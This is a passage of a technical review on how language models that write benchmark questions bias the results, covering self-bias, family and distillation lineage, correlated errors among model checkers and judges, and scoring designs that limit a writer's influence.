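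The other 19 judges kept nearly the same ranks. Their rank correlation between the two tests was 0.979, and their Kendall's τ of 0.906 implies that only eight of the 171 pairs of judges changed order. Six of the 19 belong to the same model families as the writers: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, two open-weight GPT models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Given the correlation, none of them can have moved more than four places. The experiment therefore suggests strong self-bias and little family bias, though a small family bonus could leave the ranks unchanged.

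If writing the questions raises only the writer's own score, each writer's rank is fairer on the test the other wrote. With the model that wrote each test left out, GPT-5.5 would rank sixth of 20 and Opus tenth. GPT-5.5 would still be ahead of Opus, but its second place on the main leaderboard is probably too high.

This effect may be a different size for questions written from documents. In this benchmark, the software assigns the writer a flaw to plant, such as an "evasive" reply, and judges have to recognise the writer's version of that flaw to answer correctly. A question written from a document, such as when a bridge opened, leaves less room for the writer's interpretation.

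### Programming tasks written by older relatives

Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues (2026) looked for family bias in *DevBench* and found no sign of it. The benchmark has 1,800 tasks in which a model fills in missing code. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 each wrote about 600 of them. The researchers tested nine newer models, six of which belong to the same family as one of the writers.

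The analysis used a logistic regression to predict the odds that a given model passes a given task. The regression accounted for the tested model, the writer's family, the programming language, the type of task and the length of the missing code. It also included a term for whether the tested model and the writer belonged to the same family. Because the regression already adjusts for how strong each model is and how hard each writer family's tasks are, this term measures the interaction between the two, that is, whether models do better or worse on tasks written by their own family. The effect was small and not statistically significant. The models also ranked similarly on each writer's tasks, with a rank correlation of at least 0.91.

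Kumarappan and colleagues don't report the term's size or margin of error, so it is unclear how large a bonus their data could rule out. A rough calculation from the number of tasks and models gives a standard error of about one percentage point. A family bonus of three points or more would probably have shown up, but a bonus of one point could easily have gone unnoticed.

Two features of the benchmark leave less room for bias than most multiple-choice tests do. It grades answers by running the code against hidden tests, and the software rejected 89 of the 2,052 draft tasks because they failed to run or had invalid syntax. Two people then reviewed each remaining task without knowing which model had written it, and their reviews led to 122 more rejections. A model can still build a mistaken assumption into the hidden tests it writes, but its reference solution has to run alongside them.

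No model in this study took a test it had written. GPT-5.5 took tasks written by GPT-4o, a much older model, so the result is evidence about family bias but not about self-bias. It is also compatible with the result for the judges, where the writers' scores changed but those of other models in their families did not.

### Calculations that can create or hide a bias

Zheng and colleagues, who compared six models as question writers across nine versions of their test, also measured how models did on tests from their own family. For each tested model, their formula is:

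family advantage = average score on tests by its own family − average score on tests by other families

Used alone, this formula counts differences in question difficulty as an advantage or disadvantage, which is the error described at the start. In the first table, where neither model has a bonus, it gives model A an advantage of 20 points and model B a disadvantage of 20. Removing the effect of difficulty requires calculating the same difference for unrelated models and subtracting it from the result. Zheng and colleagues do use the other writers' combined results as a reference when they interpret their gaps.

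The paper describes the self and family effects as dependent on the test. Bias may be stronger in some subjects than in others, but differences in difficulty could also make the apparent advantage vary from test to test, even if no model had a bonus. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the roughly 22% of answers that needed grading by a model, so a preference for Gemini's style could also look like a family effect.

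Screening can cause the opposite problem and hide a bias. In *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (Yoa, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), models write puzzles about flawed text, such as finding the sentence that doesn't belong in a paragraph. A "teacher" model writes a puzzle, an "orchestrator" model checks it and a "student" model tries to solve it. If the student succeeds, the teacher writes a harder version. The puzzle enters the benchmark once the student fails. If the student is still succeeding at the limit on attempts, the last valid puzzle is used.

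Models from four families (GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama) each produced 700 puzzles this way, and 12 models then took all four sets. Each family supplied both the teacher and the student for its own set. A family's models may therefore score higher on that set because the writing is familiar, and lower because the set was built from puzzles that one of them failed. These effects could cancel out, so an interaction close to zero on this benchmark would be weak evidence that the writer has no influence.

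Yoa and colleagues also average each model's score over the four sets, which reduces the effect of any bonus a model gets on its own set but doesn't remove it. An eight-point bonus would still add two points to the model's average, which equals Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead over Llama 3.3 70B (60.0% against 58.0%). Because all four families wrote a set of the same size, their bonuses partly cancel out in the ranking, but they would cancel completely only if every family had the same bonus.

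### A second writer for document-based questions

Of these studies, only the one by Wei and colleagues changed the writer of document-based multiple-choice questions. Qwen3-30B wrote their epidemiology questions. As a check, they had DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a stronger model from another family, write new questions from a sample of 50 articles for each of the three sets. They then compared how 13 models ranked on the new questions and on the full original benchmark. Three of the 13 are Qwen models, and none is a DeepSeek model.

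The table also includes an earlier check in which Qwen3-30B wrote another set of questions from 96 new articles. This check shows how much the ranking changes with different articles and the same writer.

| | EpiQAL-A (stated facts) | EpiQAL-B (several findings combined) | EpiQAL-C (withheld conclusions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, Qwen's questions | 77% | 52% | 49% |
| Average score, DeepSeek's questions | 88% | 40% | 37% |
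| Rank correlation, Qwen and DeepSeek as writers | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| The same without the three Qwen models | 0.92 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Rank correlation, Qwen as writer both times | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

When DeepSeek wrote the questions, average scores rose 11 points on the stated-facts set and fell 12 points on the other two sets. A model that dropped from 52% to 40% on EpiQAL-B would therefore match the average drop, so its lower score wouldn't be a sign of bias.

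The rankings changed less, but still more than when Qwen wrote the questions both times. On EpiQAL-B, which has the multi-step questions, the correlation was 0.81 with a new writer and 0.95 with the same one. The second check originally included a DeepSeek model. Excluding it, so that both rows cover the same 13 models, gives the same three correlations.

Having fewer questions accounts for some of the gap. A score near 50% has a standard error of seven points with about 50 questions, and about five points with the 90 or so from the new articles. The larger error would lower the correlations somewhat, though probably not from 0.95 to 0.81. The correlations are also imprecise because they are based on only 13 models. The plausible range is roughly 0.45 to 0.94 for the correlation of 0.81, and roughly 0.3 to 0.9 for 0.74, so the two writers may in fact agree equally well on all three sets.

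Multi-step questions may still depend more on the writer, because the writer has to choose which findings to combine. Two writers can choose different findings to combine and both stay faithful to the article.

#### What the Qwen models contribute

Wei and colleagues removed the Qwen models to check whether models from the writer's own family were producing the agreement. The correlations stayed high, so they conclude that the agreement doesn't depend on those models. They are right, but on EpiQAL-C the two rankings match perfectly without the Qwen models, so all of the disagreement in the 13-model ranking must come from Qwen models changing places with the others or with each other.

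A rank correlation of 0.74 among 13 models means that the squared rank differences add up to about 95. If the ten non-Qwen models kept their order, at least one Qwen model must have moved five or more places. A fall in the Qwen models' ranks when DeepSeek wrote the questions would look like family bias in the original questions, while a rise would suggest the opposite. The published table gives only averages and correlations for DeepSeek's questions, so determining the direction would require the three Qwen models' individual scores.

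The perfect match among the other ten models was partly luck. On the original EpiQAL-C, GPT-5-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, GLM-4.5-Air and GPT-4.1-nano all scored between 56% and 60%, and a fresh sample of 50 questions would usually reorder some of them. On EpiQAL-B, removing the Qwen models lowered the correlation from 0.81 to 0.76, so the choice of writer also affected the relative scores of models related to neither writer.

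Wei and colleagues also cite as evidence that Qwen3-30B came only ninth of 15 on the EpiQAL-B questions it wrote. They rightly add that a rank alone can't test for bias. The rank also depends on the prompt. When the prompt asked the models to reason step by step, Qwen3-30B's score on the same set rose from 57% to 75%, and it came fourth.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the original scores come from questions about all 500 articles, while DeepSeek's questions cover only 50 per set. Comparing both writers' questions about the same 50 articles would have removed any effect of the choice of articles. Wei and colleagues call the test preliminary. It supports the fairly limited conclusion that these models' rankings stay broadly the same when a different model writes the questions, but it doesn't show whether Qwen models had an advantage on the questions that Qwen wrote.

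### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in nearly every respect that could affect the result.

| Study | Task | What decides the right answer | Filtering | Tested models | Items per writer | Effect of changing the writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasternak and colleagues | Find and solve an office problem | The problem the writer planted | Trial runs to remove giveaway patterns | 1 | 53 | Large drop in finding documents, mixed results overall |
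| Tang and colleagues | Judge two conversations | The flaw the writer had to plant | Model checks, plus some human checks on the main set | 21 | 652 and 107 | Both writers rank higher on their own test |
| Kumarappan and colleagues | Complete code | Hidden tests that run the code | Software checks and two human reviewers | 9 | About 600 | No significant family bonus |
| Yoa and colleagues | Find flaws in text | The flaw the writer planted | Model checks, and selection by a student model's failures | 12 | 700 | Selection could hide a bonus |
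| Zheng and colleagues | Questions in four subjects | The writer's answer key | Rules and model checks | 10–12 | About 300 per version | Depends on the test |
| Wei and colleagues | Questions about research articles | The article, as the writer reads it | Three model checkers | 13 | About 480, and questions from 50 articles | Similar rankings, with less agreement than under one writer |

Much of the apparent conflict disappears if we separate self-bias from family bias. Among the judges, the clear effect was on the two models that wrote the tests, and their relatives' scores barely changed. The programming study tested only relatives and found no significant effect. Together, these results suggest that a benchmark's readers should worry more about the score of the model that wrote it than about the scores of that model's relatives. But Khudov's wine questions are evidence of family bias,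 because Anthropic's models as a group did better on the questions Claude wrote. The judging and programming studies both used unusual tasks, so they aren't enough to dismiss that result.

Scores probably also depend on where the answer key comes from. Yuan and colleagues traced most of the self-bias in their tests to wrong keys. For programming tasks, running the code catches some of these errors before the question enters the benchmark. No similar test can confirm that a planted flaw is "evasive" and not "disorganised", so the writer's own reading has more influence. Questions written from documents fall somewhere in between, and stated facts are easier to check than multi-step conclusions.

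Human review may also have reduced the bias in the programming tasks. The reviewers most often rejected tasks that were too tidy or too simple, and a writer's habits may be most visible in such tasks. The study did not compare the tasks before and after review, so this is a guess.

Finally, several of the experiments were too small to detect a moderate bias. Suppose two models that score about 70% each write a test, and each gets a five-point bonus on its own items. The experiment would need about 660 items per writer to have an 80% chance of detecting the interaction. With 53 items per writer, the two bonuses would have to total about 35 points for the same chance of detection. These figures assume that the models' answers are independent, so they somewhat overstate the numbers needed when both models find the same items hard.

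Testing more models makes the bonus easier to detect, because it can be averaged over several models from the same family and compared with several from other families. For the epidemiology questions, testing the three Qwen models and ten models from other families could reveal a Qwen bonus as small as roughly 14 points with 50 DeepSeek-written items in a set, or about six points with a full set of about 480 DeepSeek-written items.

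## What if the writer and the tested model share training data or a teacher?

The swap experiments group models by developer, so a GPT writer and a Claude writer count as separate sources. But models from different developers can share part of their training history, which could give them the same false facts or habits of wording. Distillation creates one such link by training a student model on a teacher model's answers.

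### Two ancestries behind one name

DeepSeek made the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math models on answers from its own R1 model. If a Qwen model wrote a benchmark, an analysis that matched models by developer would count these versions as unrelated to the writer, even though their weights came from a Qwen model.

Other groups have since trained it further under new names. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) lists Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B, Polaris-7B and Light-R1-14B among the descendants of its different sizes. Polaris-4B, despite the shared name, descends from Qwen3-4B. The paper puts models in the same lineage only if they started from the same weights, so R1, the teacher, is excluded.

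The teacher's influence can last through later training. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) found traces of R1 in the responses of the two smaller models and all 12 of their descendants that it checked, on both sets of test prompts. It also covers a model trained partly on answers from both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a student can have teachers from rival companies.

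Developers often keep their training data secret, which makes it hard to look up whether two models share data or a teacher. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, describes a way to detect some of these links from the models' answers alone, by asking two models about obscure facts and counting how often they give the same wrong answer. For example, a small museum could have opened in any of a hundred years, so two models that repeatedly give the same wrong dates for such museums probably have a common source. Li reports that the test can distinguish models that share weights from models that were retrained independently.

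### How often do models make the same mistake?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a question incorrectly. The average was 60% for the 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, where random choices would give 33%, and 42% for the 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where random choices would give 13%.

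Agreement on wrong answers was higher when both models came from the same company, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face but only 2.2 on Helm. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where agreement was about 5.5 points higher for each standard deviation increase in either model's accuracy. Strong models from different companies therefore agreed on many wrong answers.

Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, both missed about 3,100 Helm questions and chose the same wrong option on all but about four. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the models. Two separately trained models would be very unlikely to match this closely, so I suspect these two share weights.

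Wrong answer keys in the leaderboards may explain part of the link between models' accuracy and how often they agree when both are marked wrong. Suppose 30 of 1,000 four-option questions have wrong keys, and two models give the true answer to all 30. Both are marked wrong on those questions, and they agree each time. If the models are weak and also both miss 300 questions with correct keys, agreeing on a third of those by chance, they agree on 39% of all the questions both are marked wrong on. If they are strong and both miss only 40 questions with correct keys, with the same rate of chance agreement, the figure is 62%, although they share no false facts in either case.

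Models seem more likely to share gaps in their knowledge than slips on facts they know. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined code in which models had made up parts of software libraries for the programming language Rust. More than one model produced 55% of the invented modules, compared with 25% of the other inventions, and the paper suggests that gaps in the training data explain the difference. *HACK* (2025) tested pairs of Mistral, Llama and Gemma models on questions that both models had shown they had the knowledge to answer. Only 9–16% of the errors made by either model were shared by both. A second model should therefore catch many of a writer's slips, but it may miss errors about obscure subjects that few web pages cover.

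Models from the same family still tend to miss the same questions more often than models from different families do. Among 17 models that answer questions about images, *Hidden Clones* (2026) found that the correlation between two models' patterns of right and wrong answers averaged 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. Some of the 0.53 reflects questions that are hard for every model.

### Wrong keys that every checker accepts

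The usual protection against wrong answer keys is to have several models check each item, but this works less well when the models share mistakes. Suppose a writer drafts 10,000 items, 1,000 of them with wrong keys, and each of three checkers accepts 8% of those.

| Rule for accepting an item | Wrong keys left if checkers err independently | If their errors have a correlation of 0.56 | If they always err together |
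|---|---|---|---|
| All three must accept | 0.5 | 45 | 80 |
| At least two must accept | 18 | 53 | 80 |

If the checkers are independent, the first figure is 1,000 × 0.08³. If they always err together, the second and third checkers catch nothing that the first missed. The middle column assumes that the three checkers share a single verdict on 56% of the wrong keys and decide independently on the rest.

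The 8% and the 0.56 come from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They had GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better response in each of 400 pairs. Each judge was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors overlapped heavily despite their different developers. In a wider comparison of six strong judges, pairs of judges from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models.

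A standard formula converts such correlations into an equivalent number of independent votes. For k judges with an average error correlation of ρ:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For these three judges, the result is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or 1.4 effective votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports 2.2 effective votes for nine judges from seven model families. The judges had to decide whether one sentence followed from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right only 91% of the time.

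Both studies may overstate the problem for answer keys. Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, but those people were divided on many of the items. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, mistakes in the reference labels could inflate the correlation. If 3% of the labels were wrong and the judges otherwise erred independently, the label errors alone would produce a correlation of about 0.36. The researchers tested random label errors and found that they made little difference, but they used ten weaker judges whose own mistakes were far more common.

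Most wrong answer keys that pass the checks match a mistake the checkers share, so a tested model that shares training data or a teacher with the checkers is likely to give the same wrong answers. In the example, 45 wrong keys among roughly 9,000 accepted items could raise that model's score by at most half a percentage point and lower a better-informed model's score by as much. Removing easy items afterwards would increase the effect.

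### When a judge's own answer acts as the key

Most measurements of lineage bias concern judges, which multiple-choice tests don't need. Two of these experiments are still informative about model-written questions, because the judge had no answer key and relied on its own answer or knowledge.

Kim and colleagues rescored models on the Helm questions, using the answers of one model, the judge, as the key. This raised the scores of models less accurate than the judge, often most for models from the same company, and lowered the scores of more accurate ones. The judge didn't write the questions, so their wording and choice of subject can't explain the result. Here the wrong-key effect described earlier extends to models related to the judge.

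Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity directly instead of relying on brand names. Their measure, CAPA, compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. Independent models would agree on 65% of the questions: 64% where both are right, plus about 1% where they pick the same wrong option. If the two models actually agree on 85%, their CAPA is 0.57. (The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option.)

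Nine judges then marked free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions. Models more similar to the judge tended to get higher marks, with an average correlation of 0.84. More accurate models also tend to resemble a strong judge, but after adjusting for accuracy the correlation was still 0.35–0.65, depending on the judge. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version.

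### Does a teacher favour its students?

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested distillation more directly in *Preference Leakage*. They trained copies of one base model, Mistral-7B, on 30,000 answers from either GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Flash, then had two judges compare the students' responses. The leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate under its related judge exceeds its average under both judges. A score of 23.6% means a student with an average win rate of 50% would win 62% of comparisons under the related judge and 38% under the other.

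| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The judge had taught the model that wrote them | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The effect was almost as strong after two rounds of distillation as after one, and much stronger than the effect of belonging to the same model family. But the results in this table come from only one pair of teachers. When Li and colleagues paired GPT-4o with Llama 3.3 in the main experiment, the score was close to zero.

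Much of the leakage came from style. In a later test, rewriting the responses to remove their stylistic features cut the leakage score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was also lowest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics. Multiple-choice tests are graded by comparing option letters, so a student can't gain marks by writing like its teacher, and these scores would greatly overstate the bias in such a test. A student might still interpret its teacher's questions more easily, but Li and colleagues didn't test this, because they used the teachers to write training answers, not test questions.

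### How much do judges favour their own family?

To separate family bias from real differences in quality, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected human ratings of 5,364 responses from nine models. The same nine models also served as judges. In simplified form, the regression was:

judge's score = judge's leniency + β × human score + γ (if the response is the judge's own) + λ (if it comes from a relative)

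Here β measures how closely the judge's scores follow the human ratings, γ is self-bias and λ is family bias. GPT and Claude judges gave models from their own families higher scores than the human ratings warranted, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0. The self-bias was small but comparable to the 0.02 gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it was enough to change which of the two ranks higher.

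Noise in the human ratings could inflate these estimates, because the regression would then miss some real differences in quality. Family bias remained when the researchers used other models' ratings as the reference, though those models may share preferences with the judges.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, found that strong models acting as judges mostly preferred their own answers when those answers were better. But when Qwen2.5-72B's answer was wrong and the other model's was right, Qwen still chose its own 86% of the time on mathematics problems and 73% on MMLU.

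In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) replied that the selected questions are ones the judge couldn't answer. As a control, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge prefers that answer about as often, it isn't favouring itself. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. On MMLU, however, seven of 11 models still favoured their own wrong answers, by 19 percentage points for Qwen2.5-72B.

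I think the control is stronger evidence about whether judges favour themselves than about whether they are fair. Roytburg and colleagues got similar results when they used only replacement answers that made the same mistake as the judge. A judge can therefore favour a particular wrong answer no matter which model gives it, just as every model that matches a wrong answer key gets credit.

Newer judges don't show a consistent preference for themselves either. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on pairs of responses that two other models had rated as about equal. Eight judges favoured their own responses, nine favoured the alternatives and three showed almost no bias. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose its own response 23 percentage points more often than the baseline, while an R1 model from the same company did so ten points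 less often than the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 23 points below the baseline, although its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had favoured itself in *Play Favorites*. A bias measured in one model may therefore not apply to other models from the same company, including its successors.

### What changing the writer can't reveal

Recent experiments that swap the question writer can detect an advantage that one model family has over another, but not a mistake that all the writers share. In *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026), models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini families each wrote 560 questions, and the tested models ranked almost identically on all three sets (0.987 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings). *IndustrialKnowEval* (2026) uses a tighter design, with Qwen-Plus and Claude Opus 5.5 writing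 questions from the same 100 texts.

Suppose models A and B each write 1,000 items on the same subject, and both answer keys contain the same 50 wrong answers. A and B repeat those mistakes when tested. Model C, from a third family, gives the right answers.

| Tested model | True accuracy | Score when A writes | Score when B writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| B | 75% | 80% | 80% |
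| C | 83% | 78% | 78% |

The two tests agree perfectly and the interaction is zero, yet both put the best model last. Kumarappan and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their programming benchmark, where using several writers can't remove patterns that all of them learned from the same public code. A third writer with the same false facts would produce the same table. Checking the 50 keys against a reliable source would expose the error.

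## How can a benchmark be built and reported to limit the writer's influence?

A developer can dilute a writer's influence by mixing several writers, or isolate it by recording who wrote each item and excluding items from a comparison if any of the compared models helped write them. These methods are hard to combine, because if every model helped write every item, all the items would have to be excluded.

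### Mixing writers

Yuan and colleagues, who traced self-bias to wrong keys, subject matter and wording, also built a method to reduce it, called Silencer. It uses three or more writers:

1. Each writer lists ways in which questions can vary, such as the topic or the number of reasoning steps. Every writer then reads all the lists, merges the best entries and writes questions from random combinations of them.
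2. A randomly chosen writer rewords each question without changing its meaning. The draw includes the original writer, so with three writers about a third of the questions go back to the model that wrote them.
3. All the writers answer the reworded question. The original writer reads their answers and reasoning, then decides the final key.
4. The program combines the writers' tests, giving a larger share to those that seem less biased.

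The program has to estimate bias without a human-written test for comparison. It assumes that a less biased test agrees better with the combined result. It starts with equal shares, averages each model's scores over all the tests, and calculates the Pearson correlation r between each test's scores and those averages. The new shares are:

share of a test = its r / sum of r over all tests

The program counts negative correlations as practically zero. It then recalculates the averages with the new shares and repeats this until the shares stop changing.

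In this invented example, models A, B and C each write a test and take all three. Every test has an average score of 60%, so the scores need no adjustment for difficulty.

| | A's test | B's test | C's test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 70% | 66% | 72% |
| Model B | 60% | 72% | 54% | 62% |
| Model C | 40% | 38% | 60% | 46% |
| Correlation with the average | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.38 | |
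| Items in a 500-item mix | 218 | 198 | 84 | |

Model C scores at least 20 points higher on the test it wrote than on the others, so that test agrees poorly with the average and gets a small share of the combined test. This lowers C's combined score from 46% to 43%, still above the 38–40% it gets on the other writers' tests. Another round would reduce C's test to 70 items.

The method is much worse at detecting when a test written by the leading model exaggerates that model's lead. If A's test had instead given A 90%, B 55% and C 35%, its correlation would still be 0.98, and it would keep 212 of the 500 items.

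The weighting also makes little difference when there are few writers. With three writers, Yuan and colleagues measured a self-bias of 0.030 with weighting and 0.031 with equal shares. With seven, the figures were 0.005 and 0.008. A developer with three or four writers can therefore use equal shares and lose little.

### Where the gains come from

Over three subjects and two ways of writing questions, Silencer reduced average self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009 and raised the correlation with human-written tests from 0.655 to 0.833. It used about 30% more tokens. For one of the two writing methods, BenchMaker, Yuan and colleagues also published results for each stage. These are averages over the three subjects:

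| Version | Self-bias | Correlation with human-written tests |
|---|---|---|
| One writer | 0.104 | 0.71 |
| Add pooled topics, rewording and revised keys | 0.082 | 0.74 |
| Add an equal mix of writers | 0.016 | 0.83 |
| Weight the mix | 0.007 | 0.86 |

Mixing the writers accounts for about two-thirds of the fall in self-bias, and dilution can explain nearly all of mixing's effect. The experiments used random groups of three to seven writers, so a model's own questions made up about a fifth of a typical mix. Dilution alone would therefore reduce a self-bias of 0.082 to about 0.016. Yuan and colleagues didn't test a mix without the earlier steps, so those steps may add little once several writers take part.

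Revising the keys improved them only slightly. The share of correct keys, as judged by o3-mini, rose from 0.877 to 0.892, so about seven of every eight wrong keys remained. Gemini 2.0 Flash's keys got slightly worse. The overall gain may be small partly because the original writer still makes the final decision on each key.

A mixed test still favours the model families that helped to write it. If those families wrote equal shares and gain equal bonuses, the bonuses cancel out among them, but an equally good model from any other family gets no bonus and ranks below theirs. Measurements of self-bias can miss this advantage because the writers' bonuses also raise the reference average. In the Silencer experiments, seven of the 16 possible reference models were writers.

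### Leaving out the writer's family

If each item has one recorded writer, a developer can leave out the items written by a model's own family when scoring that model. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) did this in *DynamicMCPBench* for 24 models, using 750 tasks that were written by models from several families and require outside software tools.

A small average bias can hide a large bias for one model near the top of the ranking. The average own-family advantage was only half a point, and the ranking without own-family tasks had a correlation of 0.997 with the original. However, GLM-5.1 solved 71.9% of the tasks its own family wrote and 46.4% of the rest. Without its family's tasks, its score fell from 50.3% to 46.4% and it dropped from second place to third.

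This way of scoring also has a flaw, because each model is scored on a different set of items. Suppose models A and B are equally good and no model does better on its own family's items, but A's family wrote easier ones. Every model scores 80% on those and 60% on the items from families B, C and D. Without its own family's items, A scores 60%, while B is still scored on A's easier items and gets 67%. GLM-5.1 may have lost its place for the same reason, if its family's tasks were easier for every model.

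A fairer rule is to compare two models only on items that neither model's family wrote. Models A and B would then both score 60%. If four families write equal numbers of items, comparing models from two of them uses half of the test.

A similar check works for difficulty screening. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual grammar benchmark, uses models from five families to find difficult items. For each family, it selects the items that at least two of the other four models answered incorrectly, then measures how much that family's scores change compared with the other families' scores. For answers that need a judge, *CoEval* (2026) excludes every judge from the tested model's company.

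### Other measures and their costs

The simplest protection is to use a writer from a model family that isn't being tested. Xu and colleagues had Gemini, GPT and Claude models each write and judge a Bemba translation test for three open models. The ranking was the same on all three tests, with Gemma first, Mistral second and Qwen third, so Gemma's lead didn't depend on having Gemini, another Google model, as the writer. The gaps between the open models were wide, however, so the result doesn't show that an outside writer can reliably rank models with similar scores.

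Determining the answers independently of the model that wrote the questions removes the largest known source of self-bias. Chen and Liu (2026) built *SemVerBench* from questions about whether a software version satisfies a rule such as "at least 2.0 but below 3". Claude, GPT and Gemini each proposed 60 items, and another 60 came from official test suites. Chen and Liu discarded the models' proposed answers and computed each answer with two independently written programs, keeping an item only if the programs agreed.

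GPT-4.1 scored ten points higher on GPT's items than on the other two models' items, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Gemini scored 14 points lower on its own items. Each gap mixes bias with difficulty, but if models got a bonus on items written by their own family, the average gaps for the three families should add up to a positive number. They add up to −3 (about +3 for Claude, +8 for GPT and −14 for Gemini). Harder Gemini items would explain the whole pattern. With only 60 items per writer, a bonus of a few points could still have gone undetected.

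No model wrote the official items, but they were too easy to be much help. The tested models got 93–99% of them right, perhaps partly because the test suites are public.

Few document-based questions have answers that a program can calculate. Code can take a date or an amount from a table, and templates like those in Tashkovska and colleagues' video benchmark can turn it into a question. Someone still has to check the reasoning when a conclusion combines two passages.

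| Measure | What it reduces | What remains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer from an untested family | Self-bias and family bias | Shared training data or a shared teacher | The best writer may be a model that needs testing |
| Equal mix of writers | Each model's own bonus | An advantage over families that didn't write | Access to several strong writers |
| Comparing models only on items neither family wrote | Self-bias and family bias | Errors that all the writers share | Fewer items per comparison |
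| Rewording by another model | The writer's style | The rewording model's style | Extra calls, and possible changes in meaning |
| Keeping only the most varied items | Repetitive wording | Wrong keys | About four times as many drafts |
| Fixed templates | Style and free choice of question | The template designer's choices | A narrow range of questions |
| Keys from code or source data | Wrong keys | Choice of subject and wording | Suits few multi-hop questions |
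| Human audit of disputed items | Wrong or ambiguous keys | Errors that nobody disputes | Expert time |

### A plan for 500 items

Suppose a developer wants to compare 12 models, three from each of families A, B, C and D, on 500 four-option items that each require two passages to answer. The plan below keeps each writer's items separate instead of blending writers' work, so it has no rewording step. The statistical estimates assume scores near 70% and independent answers.

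The developer collects documents newer than the models' training data and forms 165 pairs of related passages. One model from each of the four families drafts three items from every pair. If 60% of drafts pass the checks, all four writers will have a usable item for about 127 pairs. The developer keeps 125 of these pairs and one item per writer from each, for a total of 500 items. Because the writers are swapped while the passages stay the same, differences between their tests can't come from the documents. At the roughly 25 cents per draft that Islam and colleagues paid for their textbook questions, the 1,980 drafts would cost about $490.

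Two models from a fifth and a sixth family check every draft question. Before seeing the answer key, they answer the question with both passages, with each passage alone and with neither. A draft passes if at least one checker matches the key when given both passages and neither checker can do so reliably when a passage is missing. Requiring both checkers to succeed would remove more of the hard questions. The models being tested play no part in selecting questions.

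**Testing.** All 12 models answer all 500 items with the passages supplied and the options shuffled.

To audit the benchmark, two people each review 200 items without seeing the writer, the key or any model's answer. They choose 100 items at random, and the other 100 are disputed. An item is disputed if the checkers disagree, or if only models from the writer's own family tend to match the key. The random items are necessary because they can catch mistakes that every model shares, which cause no dispute. If there are more than 100 disputed items, the reviewers should review them all.

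The reviewers should work out the answers themselves instead of rating how good the questions look. In the study by Kamiński and colleagues, annotators judged 99% of the questions valid but only 79% of the reference answers fully correct. At ten minutes per item, the two reviewers would need about 67 hours in total. The developer then corrects or removes the faulty items and rescores every model.

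**Scoring.** A comparison between a model from A and one from B uses only the 250 items written by models from C and D. If C's writer was trained on A's outputs, its items aren't neutral, and the benchmark's developer should leave them out too. With 250 items, the margin of error on the gap between two models is about eight points, and smaller gaps should count as ties. Reliably detecting a three-point gap would take at least 1,800 neutral items, so the whole test would need at least 3,600.

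**Stopping.** The developer should fix the stopping rules before testing starts:

- Three or more wrong keys among the 100 random items stop publication until people have checked the whole set. A test with 5% wrong keys would fail this rule 88% of the time, and a test with 1% would fail it 8% of the time.
- A clear own-family bonus stops publication of an overall ranking based on all 500 items. The developer can still publish the comparisons on neutral items. This design could usually detect an average bonus of about five points across the four families, or about nine points for a single family. Smaller bonuses could escape notice, which is a reason to use the neutral items even when the test finds no bias.

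### What a report should disclose

Readers can judge the writer's influence for themselves if the report includes:

- the exact version of every writer, checker and rewording model, with any known shared training lineage;
- the prompts, the source documents and the rules for selecting passages;
- the number of drafts from each writer, and how many failed each check;
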